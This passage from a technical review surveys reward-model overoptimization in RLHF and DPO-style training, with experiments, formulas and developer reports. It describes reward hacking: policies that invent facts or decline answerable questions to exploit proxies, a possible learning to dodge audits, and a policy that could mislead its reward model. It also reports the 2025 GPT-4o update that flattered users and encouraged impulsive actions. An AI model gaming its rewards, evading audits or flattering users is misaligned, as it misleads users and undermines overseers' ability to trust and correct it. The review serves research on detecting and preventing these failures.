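Under periodic retraining, the developer finishes a training run, collects a batch of labels on the resulting policy's outputs, retrains the reward model and starts another run. Under continuous online labeling, people compare responses while the policy trains, and the developer updates the reward model during the same run. A developer can also adapt the reward model to the policy without new labels, which is cheaper but adds no new human judgments.

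Online labeling dates back to the start of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected comparisons as their agents learned video games and simulated robot tasks. Bai and colleagues brought a periodic version to language models in 2022, updating their preference models and policies roughly weekly with fresh human feedback. They wanted to improve the preference models' poor calibration at high scores, where they had few comparisons. Meta's Llama reports also describe repeated retraining, and DPO has online versions that need no separate reward model.

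### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how overoptimization changes over several rounds of RLHF. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the preferred one. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these labels and used PPO to optimize a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so the policies could move far enough to overoptimize.

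They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and varied three parts of the procedure.

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | newest 1,000 labels; all labels so far; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | all labels worked best |
| Reward model | newest; mean or minimum of all rounds' models; average of their weights | little difference at 70 million parameters |
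| Starting policy | original fine-tuned policy; latest policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | original policy was most robust |

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. With each further round, the proxy and gold rewards moved closer together, and gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. When each run started from the original policy, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence, however the data were combined.

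Keeping all the labels had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage probably comes from the amount of data, since this method trained the final reward model on four times as many labels as the other two. But using only the newest 1,000 labels also greatly improved on the first round, which had the same number. This suggests that the source of the labels matters as well as the quantity.

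Combining reward models from different rounds, by taking either the mean or the minimum, worked substantially better with 160-million-parameter proxies and approached the results of keeping all the data. However, both methods require running every earlier reward model during training.

The choice of starting policy had the most serious consequences. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much. Blending weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had already overoptimized badly could not recover. The KL penalty in the blended runs measured distance from each round's starting policy, so total drift could accumulate, as it does when a developer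 refreshes the reference policy within a run.

Restarting from the original policy discards the exploits that earlier policies learned, while the reward model's training data keeps the labels that expose them. Restarting also discards the useful things those policies learned, so the policy has to relearn them every round. Wolf and colleagues therefore consider restarting the most robust option but the least flexible, and they suspect that blending could match it after more rounds or with better reward models.

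Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Comparing the full distributions of proxy and gold reward, which can reveal errors that averages can miss, also showed that the two diverged again in every round once the policy's outputs differed greatly from the newest data. The small size of the reward models may partly explain the plateau, since larger ones did better.

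Four rounds took 4,000 labels, which cost little when a model supplies them. With human labelers, the developer would also have to wait for new labels before each round and pay to train another reward model and another policy.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can fail because the policy's training ignores the fact that its outputs become the reward model's next training data. They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on those outputs.

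A change in the policy affects its reward in two ways. It makes some responses more probable under the current reward model, and it changes the data that will determine the next one. PPO and similar algorithms account only for the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues derive the second, which they call the parameter-steering term. If the reward model learns by squared error from true utilities U, a simplified version adds this correction to each response's score r:

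−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two responses both score 2 but have true utilities of 2 and 0.5. If the squared gradient is 1 for both and γ is 0.5, the correction leaves the first score at 2 and lowers the second to 1.25. It therefore penalizes responses whose scores would fall under accurate retraining.

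Without the correction, the policy may move to a new error by the time retraining has fixed the last one. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure "alignment collapse". They also claim that retraining on exploitative outputs reinforces the errors. That claim is harder to accept in general, because accurate labels on an overrated response should lower its score. Their experiments suggest that the failure depends on the reward model being too small or forgetting too much.

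In an artificial problem with ten-dimensional actions, the reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on the 50 most recent samples. Ordinary training first approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. But widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this drift without any correction. Keeping the full history of samples also let ordinary training approach the best action, whereas keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. These last two results agree with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the labels is best.

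Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the correction during policy training. True utility is unknown in practice, so one variant of FPO estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If an update lowered a response's score from 2.0 to 1.6, this variant treats the response as still overrated and lowers its score further.

The simplification does more than reduce computation. The exact steering term favors any data that would raise the reward model's scores for the policy's outputs, whether or not the outputs deserve higher scores. A policy that fully anticipates retraining could therefore gain by producing data that mislead the reward model, although Gauthier and colleagues describe such a policy as self-correcting. The simplified correction accounts only for how training on a response would change that response's own score, so it favors accurate scoring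 when the labels are accurate.

The language model test was small. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and training updated only the last layer of the reward model. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the "true" preferences, based on the probability it assigned to each response. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens to one prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

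FPO with access to the true preferences beat ordinary training in 440 comparisons and lost 256, with 121 ties. However, it used those preferences to judge all eight candidates at each step, while ordinary training used them only to label the chosen one. The version that estimates the error, which had no such advantage, won 242 comparisons and lost 201, with 374 ties. These results come from one random seed. The comparisons were only among trained policies, so they don't show that ordinary training had collapsed.

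### Adapting the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without collecting new labels. An ordinary reward model takes only the text of a response as input, while the reward model in R2M also receives the policy's hidden states for that text. An attention layer selects information from these states and mixes it into the features used to calculate the reward. The mixture starts with the original features alone and gradually gives more weight to the information from the policy.

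After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to score the first higher than the second. A second loss term widens the score differences among responses to the same prompt. R2M updates only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, so it adds little compute compared with retraining the whole reward model.

The next table shows results with RLOO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. Instruction scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B, and summary scores are win rates on Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B.

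| Method | Instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Reward model with extra training beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Updating only the scoring layer | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to provide useful information, since the instruction score fell to 25.4% when Huang, Xia and colleagues replaced them with random noise. In the Llama setup, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after R2M training.

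R2M's training labels come from the reward model's own scores. If three responses score 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, and the last one scores high because of padding, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the padded response even more strongly. The hidden states might still help the model detect the padding, but nothing in the labels marks it as a mistake. The experiments show better final policies but don't show how gold reward changes as optimization continues, so they don't establish how much R2M delays overoptimization.

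### How often to audit

New judgments, or audits, can also enter the policy's reward directly, without retraining the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) study such audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, comparing reward models to regulators. They define "rent" as proxy reward minus gold reward, with both on a common scale. In their runs without audits, rent made up 41% to 66% of the policies' final gain in proxy reward. Gold reward mostly leveled off rather than falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

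During training, the program audits each response with probability p. An unaudited response receives its proxy reward, and an audited one receives

gold reward − F · max(0, rent − tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine, and the tolerance is the 90th percentile of rent before reinforcement learning. To test whether frequent small fines work better than rare large ones, Wang, Du and colleagues kept p · F equal to 1. The policy and proxy were both Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, and the gold reward averaged two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Because the audits had put gold reward into training, two Gemma 4 models judged the final policies against the starting policy. Each run generated about 307,000 responses, which gives the approximate number of gold scores in the table.

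| Audit | F | Gold scores used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 6,000 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 15,000 | about 70.8% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 61,000 | 71.4% |
| Gold reward without fines, 5% | 0 | 15,000 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, about 8% | 20 | 26,000 | 73.1% |

Win rate rose by an average of 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of that gain came from raising the probability from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% used four times as many gold scores and added less than one point.

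Rare fines seem to work badly because they make training erratic. If a response has a gold reward of 0.5 and exceeds the tolerance by 0.6, its audited reward is −2.5 with F = 5 and −29.5 with F = 50. The expected fine is the same, but with F = 50 a few responses can dominate an update.

Targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than a proxy from another model family did. Per audit, they raised the win rate about as much as random audits at the 5% rate. The number of targeted audits was less predictable, because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed, which raised the audit rate from the planned 5% to about 8%. The share of responses just below the audit threshold was also about 3.6 percentage points higher than under random audits. This could mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

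The experiment doesn't show how often to retrain a reward model, because the audits never changed the proxy. It also doesn't estimate the cost of human labels. Human auditors would have to score responses on the same scale as the proxy reward, which is harder to do consistently than choosing between two responses.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

A new reward model can replace one failure with another. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies against two equally accurate proxies, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in their answers to 97% to 100% of test questions. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented details much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

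Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, try to predict such changes without a training run. The developer samples about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and scores them with both the old and the new reward model. For a feature f, such as length, and a change in score Δr, the forecast is

change in average f ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)

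where Cov is the covariance among responses to the same prompt. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, where a small change in reward shifts the average of f by Cov(f, Δr)/β. Early in training, κ depends instead on the learning rate and the number of steps.

For example, suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The covariance is about 13, so the forecast is that responses will get longer. The forecast would be the same even if the developer had meant only to reward section headers and the longer responses happened to contain more of them.

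Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this forecast in 54 runs, in which they continued training each of six policies with eight edited reward models and one control. The edits changed how much the reward models favored headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. The researchers excluded two edits, under a rule set in advance, because they made responses reach the length limit too often. For the other six, the forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes that it predicted consistently across policies. It explained 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps. The drop in score after deleting a feature explained only 50%, mainly because it failed to predict changes in length. For three real replacements of the reward model, the forecast explained 66%, with constants fixed beforehand.

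Quality was harder to forecast. If f is rent, the same formula predicts whether the gap between proxy and gold reward will grow, but the developer also needs gold scores for the sampled responses, about 3,200 per starting policy in this experiment. The predicted ranking of the six edits nearly matched the observed ranking after 20 to 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94), but the observed ranking had reversed by the end of the runs (−0.77). A short trial run would therefore have been misleading too. The three real replacements kept their predicted order, and all of them lowered rent and raised gold reward.

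The reversal seems related to how far the policy moved, especially after edits that made headers less valuable. The researchers recommend tracking KL divergence and repeating the forecast at later checkpoints. All these tests used the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy model.

### Errors that the labelers share

Retraining removes differences between the reward model and the labels, so it can't correct the labelers' mistakes. Suppose labelers don't have time to check facts and prefer a confident false answer to an honest "I don't know" 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the false answer's reward is then 0.85 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the false answer relative to the honest one by about 4,800.

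Each round can make this worse. As the policy produces more confident false answers, more of the new comparisons include them, and the labelers approve of them again. The reward model then agrees better with the labels where the labels are wrong. Keeping all the old data or restarting from the original policy doesn't help, because every batch contains the same labeling mistake. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not detect this failure because, as in Coste and colleagues' study, one gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results.

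Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Such biases could come from the labels, but reward models can also introduce or exaggerate them. Having careful evaluators check a sample of the labels would help tell these causes apart. If the evaluators agree with the labels but not with the reward model, more labels of the same kind should help. If they disagree with the labels, the developer needs better labels before retraining again.

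## Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, of which DPO is the best known, train a policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They take less compute and are simpler to run, but the policy can still overoptimize a learned reward because its own probabilities define one.

### DPO's loss and its implicit reward

DPO takes its score from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Its loss is the ordinary reward model loss with β · log(π/π_ref) as that score:

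−log σ(β · log[π/π_ref](chosen) − β · log[π/π_ref](rejected))

Researchers call the score the policy's implicit reward. With β = 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy has an implicit reward of 0.23. The policy always maximizes its own expected implicit reward minus the KL penalty, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

When a separate reward model overrates an unfamiliar response, the error does no harm until the policy starts to produce that response. In DPO, the policy itself defines the reward, so overrating a response means producing it more often. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how overoptimization would appear in DPO and whether a slight decline in one of the paper's plots was an example.

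### What one preference pair leaves open

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with three possible responses. The reference policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. The data contain one comparison, in which a labeler preferred A to B. Because A and B start out equally likely, DPO's loss is

log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β)

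The table follows one path that lowers this loss, with β = 0.1.

| π(A), preferred | π(B), rejected | π(C), unseen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.699 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The loss approaches zero while the preferred response almost disappears and C takes over. The loss depends only on the ratio of π(B) to π(A), so a policy that gives A 90% of the time and B with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ has the same loss as the last row. Changing β affects how fast the loss falls but doesn't rule out either policy. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning would reflect the shift to C because it averages over the policy's own responses, whereas DPO's loss is calculated only on A and B.

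The example contains two separate problems. A single label looks like a 100% preference, so the loss pushes the ratio toward infinity. The loss also doesn't determine the total probability of A and B. More labels can fix only the first problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one label favors A and another favors B. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely then minimizes the loss, even if it gives C nearly all the time.

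Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the preferred responses keep any positive probability, however small. They assume that no response appears in more than one preference pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Real preference data often have only one label per pair, and policies have far more parameters than there are pairs.

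These results show that bad solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. If every response had its own parameter, gradient descent on the pair above would raise A and lower B, and C would become less likely relative to A. But in a language model, responses share parameters. Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple model that picks each word independently. Suppose it knows five words and learns to prefer "the summary is good" to "the summary is bad". At the start, every four-word sequence has a probability of 0.0016. Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" and doesn't change the scores of the shared words. Once both scores have moved by 2, the probability of the rejected sentence has fallen to about 0.00001, but the probability of the preferred sentence has also fallen to 0.0006. The probability of "good good good good" has risen to 0.24.

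Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar shift when they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related methods all made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

But the probability of preferred responses can fall without harm. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on these responses, so they resemble its outputs. The average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero for an unchanged policy and negative for any other, so some decline is unavoidable if the policy changes. In Rafailov and colleagues' language model experiments, quality first improved as this average fell, and dropped only later.

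### IPO's fixed target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) stops the ratio from growing without limit by replacing DPO's loss with a squared one:

(log[π/π_ref](chosen) − log[π/π_ref](rejected) − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one should rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A larger rise increases the loss.

Because the target is relative to the reference policy, the trained policy can meet it and still make the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the conditions under which this happens. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, then at zero loss with τ = 0.1 the trained policy still makes it about 6.7 times as likely.

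IPO also doesn't constrain the total probability of the two compared responses. In the three-response example, any policy that gives A 148 times as often as B has zero loss, even if it gives C 99.8% of the time. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data don't cover all responses, a policy can minimize IPO's loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

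Fisch and colleagues point out another drawback of IPO. If the data show that people prefer B to A and C to B, IPO separates A and C by two target margins. Adding a direct preference for C over A strengthens the evidence that C is better, but it shrinks the separation to 4/3 of a margin.

### The same hump-shaped curve

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether overoptimization occurs in practice by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss that becomes zero once the implicit reward margin reaches 1. They ran each method with seven values of β, which led to different KL divergences, and used GPT-4 to judge how often a policy's summaries beat the human-written ones.

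For all three methods, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With small values of β, which let the policy move far from the reference, most runs did best after only 25% of one pass over the data. Repeated exposure to the same pairs therefore can't explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO generally kept the divergence lower than the other methods did, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization.

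The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence. But a quadratic function of d, the shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall without favoring that particular law. The coefficients are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they were fitted to GPT-4 win rates instead of a gold reward.

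Length was a plausible cause, since DPO is known to exaggerate a preference for longer answers. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still rose and then fell, and overoptimization may have worsened. At low divergence, the corrected policy performed worse than the ordinary one. Length predicted the implicit reward more strongly in the smallest model, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features, and correcting for one such feature still leaves others that the policy can exploit.

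The usual training statistics did not reveal overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer therefore can't use accuracy or loss to choose the best checkpoint and has to evaluate the model's responses.

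### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model but keep the simple training procedure. They train the reward model first, score pairs of responses with it, and then fit the policy's implicit reward differences to the differences in score:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · log[π/π_ref](y₁) + β · log[π/π_ref](y₂))²

If the reward model scores y₁ higher by 1.5 points and β = 1, the odds of y₁ against y₂ should rise by a factor of 4.5. This target is finite because the reward model's scores are always finite. Unlike IPO's target, it can be larger for clear preferences than for close ones. The pairs need no labels, and the reward model can be larger than the policy because it scores each response only once, before policy training begins.

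Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided the pairs cover every possible response, which no dataset does. With a single pair, distillation determines the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but, like IPO, not their sum.

A pessimistic version addresses this problem and the reward model's own errors. It uses a family of plausible reward models r₁, …, r_k and looks for the policy with the best result under the least favorable one:

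max over π, min over i, of E_π[rᵢ] − E_ref[rᵢ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In practice, training minimizes

(smallest distillation loss among the k reward models) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The reversed KL term averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes very large if the trained policy almost stops producing some of them. This prevents the shift to C in the three-response example.

This practical loss comes from a theorem that the best worst-case policy is the optimal policy for one of the reward models, specifically the optimal policy closest to the reference policy. The theorem requires the family of reward models to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, but Fisch and colleagues omit this condition. For example, if the reference policy makes two responses equally likely, and each of two reward models gives one point to a different response, then favoring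 either response does worse under one of the models. The best worst-case policy is therefore the reference policy. Under the theorem as stated, the best worst-case policy would instead favor one response.

To test distillation under biased preferences, Fisch and colleagues relabeled Reddit summaries with an oracle reward model and chose training sets of 30,000 pairs. Across these sets, the longer summary won in 20% to 80% of pairs. Overall, the oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs with a clear difference in length, so sets that favored short summaries were the most misleading. The policies and reward models all started from a small PaLM 2 model.

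When the longer summary was preferred in at most half of the comparisons, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best method was usually distilling a family of five reward models, each trained on a subset in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding only the reversed KL term to DPO gave no benefit over distillation.

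The family seems to have helped because it included reward models without the training set's bias. When the training set favored short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model trained to favor long ones. But the researchers had built the family around a bias they already knew about. A family made of different checkpoints from one training run gave no improvement. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the gain was small. The policy trained with the family won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

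### The dispute over a supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to train on DPO's loss plus an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses. In the three-response example, the added term is −log π(A), and the only policy that minimizes the combined loss always gives A. This rules out C even if C is the best response, but nothing in the data supports C.

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that the added term is a form of pessimism. They start with a contest between the policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function. The adversary minimizes

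preference loss(r) + η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

while the policy maximizes the same quantity. The baseline can be the distribution of preferred responses. The adversary has to explain the recorded preferences, but it can give a low reward to anything the data leave uncertain, so the policy gains nothing by moving to C.

If the adversary chooses the reward first, the best policy is the usual optimum π_r, which attains the value β · log Z, where Z normalizes π_r. The second term then becomes η · (β · log Z − E_base[r]). Substituting r = β · log(π_r/π_ref) + β · log Z cancels log Z and leaves −ηβ · E_base[log π_r], apart from a constant. This is a supervised loss on the baseline responses. The same substitution turns the preference loss into DPO's. The supervised term changes the direction of each pair's gradient as well as its size, whereas changing β in DPO only rescales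 it.

Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of rewards under consideration. They also need the order of moves not to matter, which they ensure with a convexity condition on that class. In the earlier example with two opposed reward models, the policy stays at 50–50 if it moves first. If the adversary moves first and has to pick one of the two models, the policy will favor one response. The adversary can keep the policy at 50–50 only if it can also choose the average of the two models.

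Huang and colleagues, who developed χPO, reject this convexity condition as unrealistic for language models. Averaging two implicit rewards corresponds to multiplying the two policies' probabilities, taking the square root and normalizing the result. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the resulting policy. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss can fail to match a policy that the data cover well. χPO doesn't need convexity, but its network must be able to represent the best policy under its mixed penalty.

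The two theorems are compatible. The dispute is about whether real networks come close enough to convexity, which a worst-case counterexample can't settle. In tests on two series of 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models, Liu, Lu and colleagues report that their method scored better on benchmarks than DPO and lowered the probability of preferred responses much less. The benchmark results are more useful evidence, because that probability can fall while a policy is still improving.

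### Offline and online training

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of responses, while online methods sample new ones from the current policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compared the two using the same IPO loss and the same preference data, which an 11-billion-parameter gold model had labeled. Offline training applied the loss directly to this data. Online training first used the data to train a proxy preference model, which then labeled the policy's new responses. The policies and proxy models each had 770 million parameters.

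Online and offline training both overoptimized on all four datasets, but online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and always reached a higher peak. The gap was largest for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain online training's advantage. They didn't compare the methods with equal compute, and such a comparison would favor offline training.

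Since online training had no extra gold labels, Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Coverage:** They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This hardly helped, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.
- **Quality:** Offline training on responses from the final online policy, relabeled by the gold model, improved only slightly on the starting policy. Responses similar to the starting policy's own were more useful.
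- **Accuracy:** The proxy models were better than offline policies at picking the preferred response. But among offline policies, higher accuracy didn't go with a higher win rate, and online policies wrote better responses even though they picked the preferred one only about half the time.

The gap also persisted with a different type of loss and with larger policies. It seems to depend on whether the comparisons are updated as the policy changes. In the three-response example, an online method would start sampling C as soon as C became common, and the proxy would compare it with A. This helps only if the proxy ranks C correctly. Tang and colleagues found that the proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which may partly explain why online training also overoptimized.

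These experiments used small models and a synthetic gold model. Fisch and colleagues cite several other studies from 2024 that favor online training, especially when the best responses are unlikely under the starting policy.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO's derivation suggests that it should find the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this is true only if the best RLHF policy makes the preferred response in every pair more likely than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response. Suppose the preferred response has a reward one point higher and β = 0.5. The KL-penalized optimum then multiplies the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by e², or about 7.4. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 20 times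 as likely as the preferred one, the optimum still makes it 2.7 times as likely.

The example shows that lowering DPO's loss doesn't guarantee agreement with human preferences, but it doesn't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima. A one-point reward lead means that 73% of labelers prefer the better response. With enough labels to estimate that percentage accurately, DPO reaches its optimum, as RLHF does, when the odds of generating the better response rather than the rejected one have risen by a factor of 7.4. Under both methods, the policy still generates the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the better one. The optima differ when labels are scarce or some responses never appear in a comparison, whatever the reference policy.

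Yang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck before it reverses the reference policy's preference, because its gradient weakens. In this example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 when the two responses become equally likely. This would slow training but not stop it, although the weight could come close to zero if the reference policy's preference were much stronger.

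Constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds constraints that push the policy to rank each pair as the labelers did, and its reported benchmark results are better than those of earlier methods. When the reference policy strongly prefers the response that labelers rejected, the constraints push the trained policy further from the reference than the KL-penalized optimum would be. This is useful if the label is right, but it gives a wrong label more influence over the policy.

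## What developers of large models report

Most of the experiments so far used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models also publish accounts of their training, but these seldom isolate the effect of one method. A controlled comparison, which changes only one method, can show that the method works at that size. A developer's statement that it uses a method shows only that it thought the method worth including in a recipe with many other parts. An incident report shows that a failure got past the developer's safeguards, but the cause it gives is usually a judgment made afterward.

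### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert cites a case in which it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

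OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

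Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original reward scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.35 points. With one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.25 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, optimizing the original reward multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by about 400. With one change the factor is 12, and with both it is 0.37.

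OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release and the results looked good, but its offline tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. These user tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they can share the bias of a reward based on user ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

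The report is strong evidence about the evaluations but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no reward weights or results from training without the new signal. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Lambert goes further and describes the new signal as overpowering the main rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. Without measurements of quality throughout training, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether stopping earlier would have helped or whether the new mix of rewards favored sycophancy from the start.

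### How DeepSeek limited learned rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. For mathematics, coding and logic, the developers calculated rewards with fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated training.

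For requests whose answers a program cannot check, such as writing tasks, the team did use learned, preference-based rewards, but only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues warn that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. As evidence, they show a run in which the score from their helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

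This resembles the curves from experiments with a gold model, but here the second measure was a coding test rather than another reward model, and the helpfulness model wasn't meant to judge coding. The decline could therefore come partly from the policy losing coding ability as it trained on other tasks, and not only from mistakes in the reward model. Guo and colleagues report limiting the final phase to 400 steps but don't compare other lengths. They did run an ablation, with a 7-billion-parameter model, on another part of the reward, a bonus for keeping the reasoning in one language. The bonus kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding scores.

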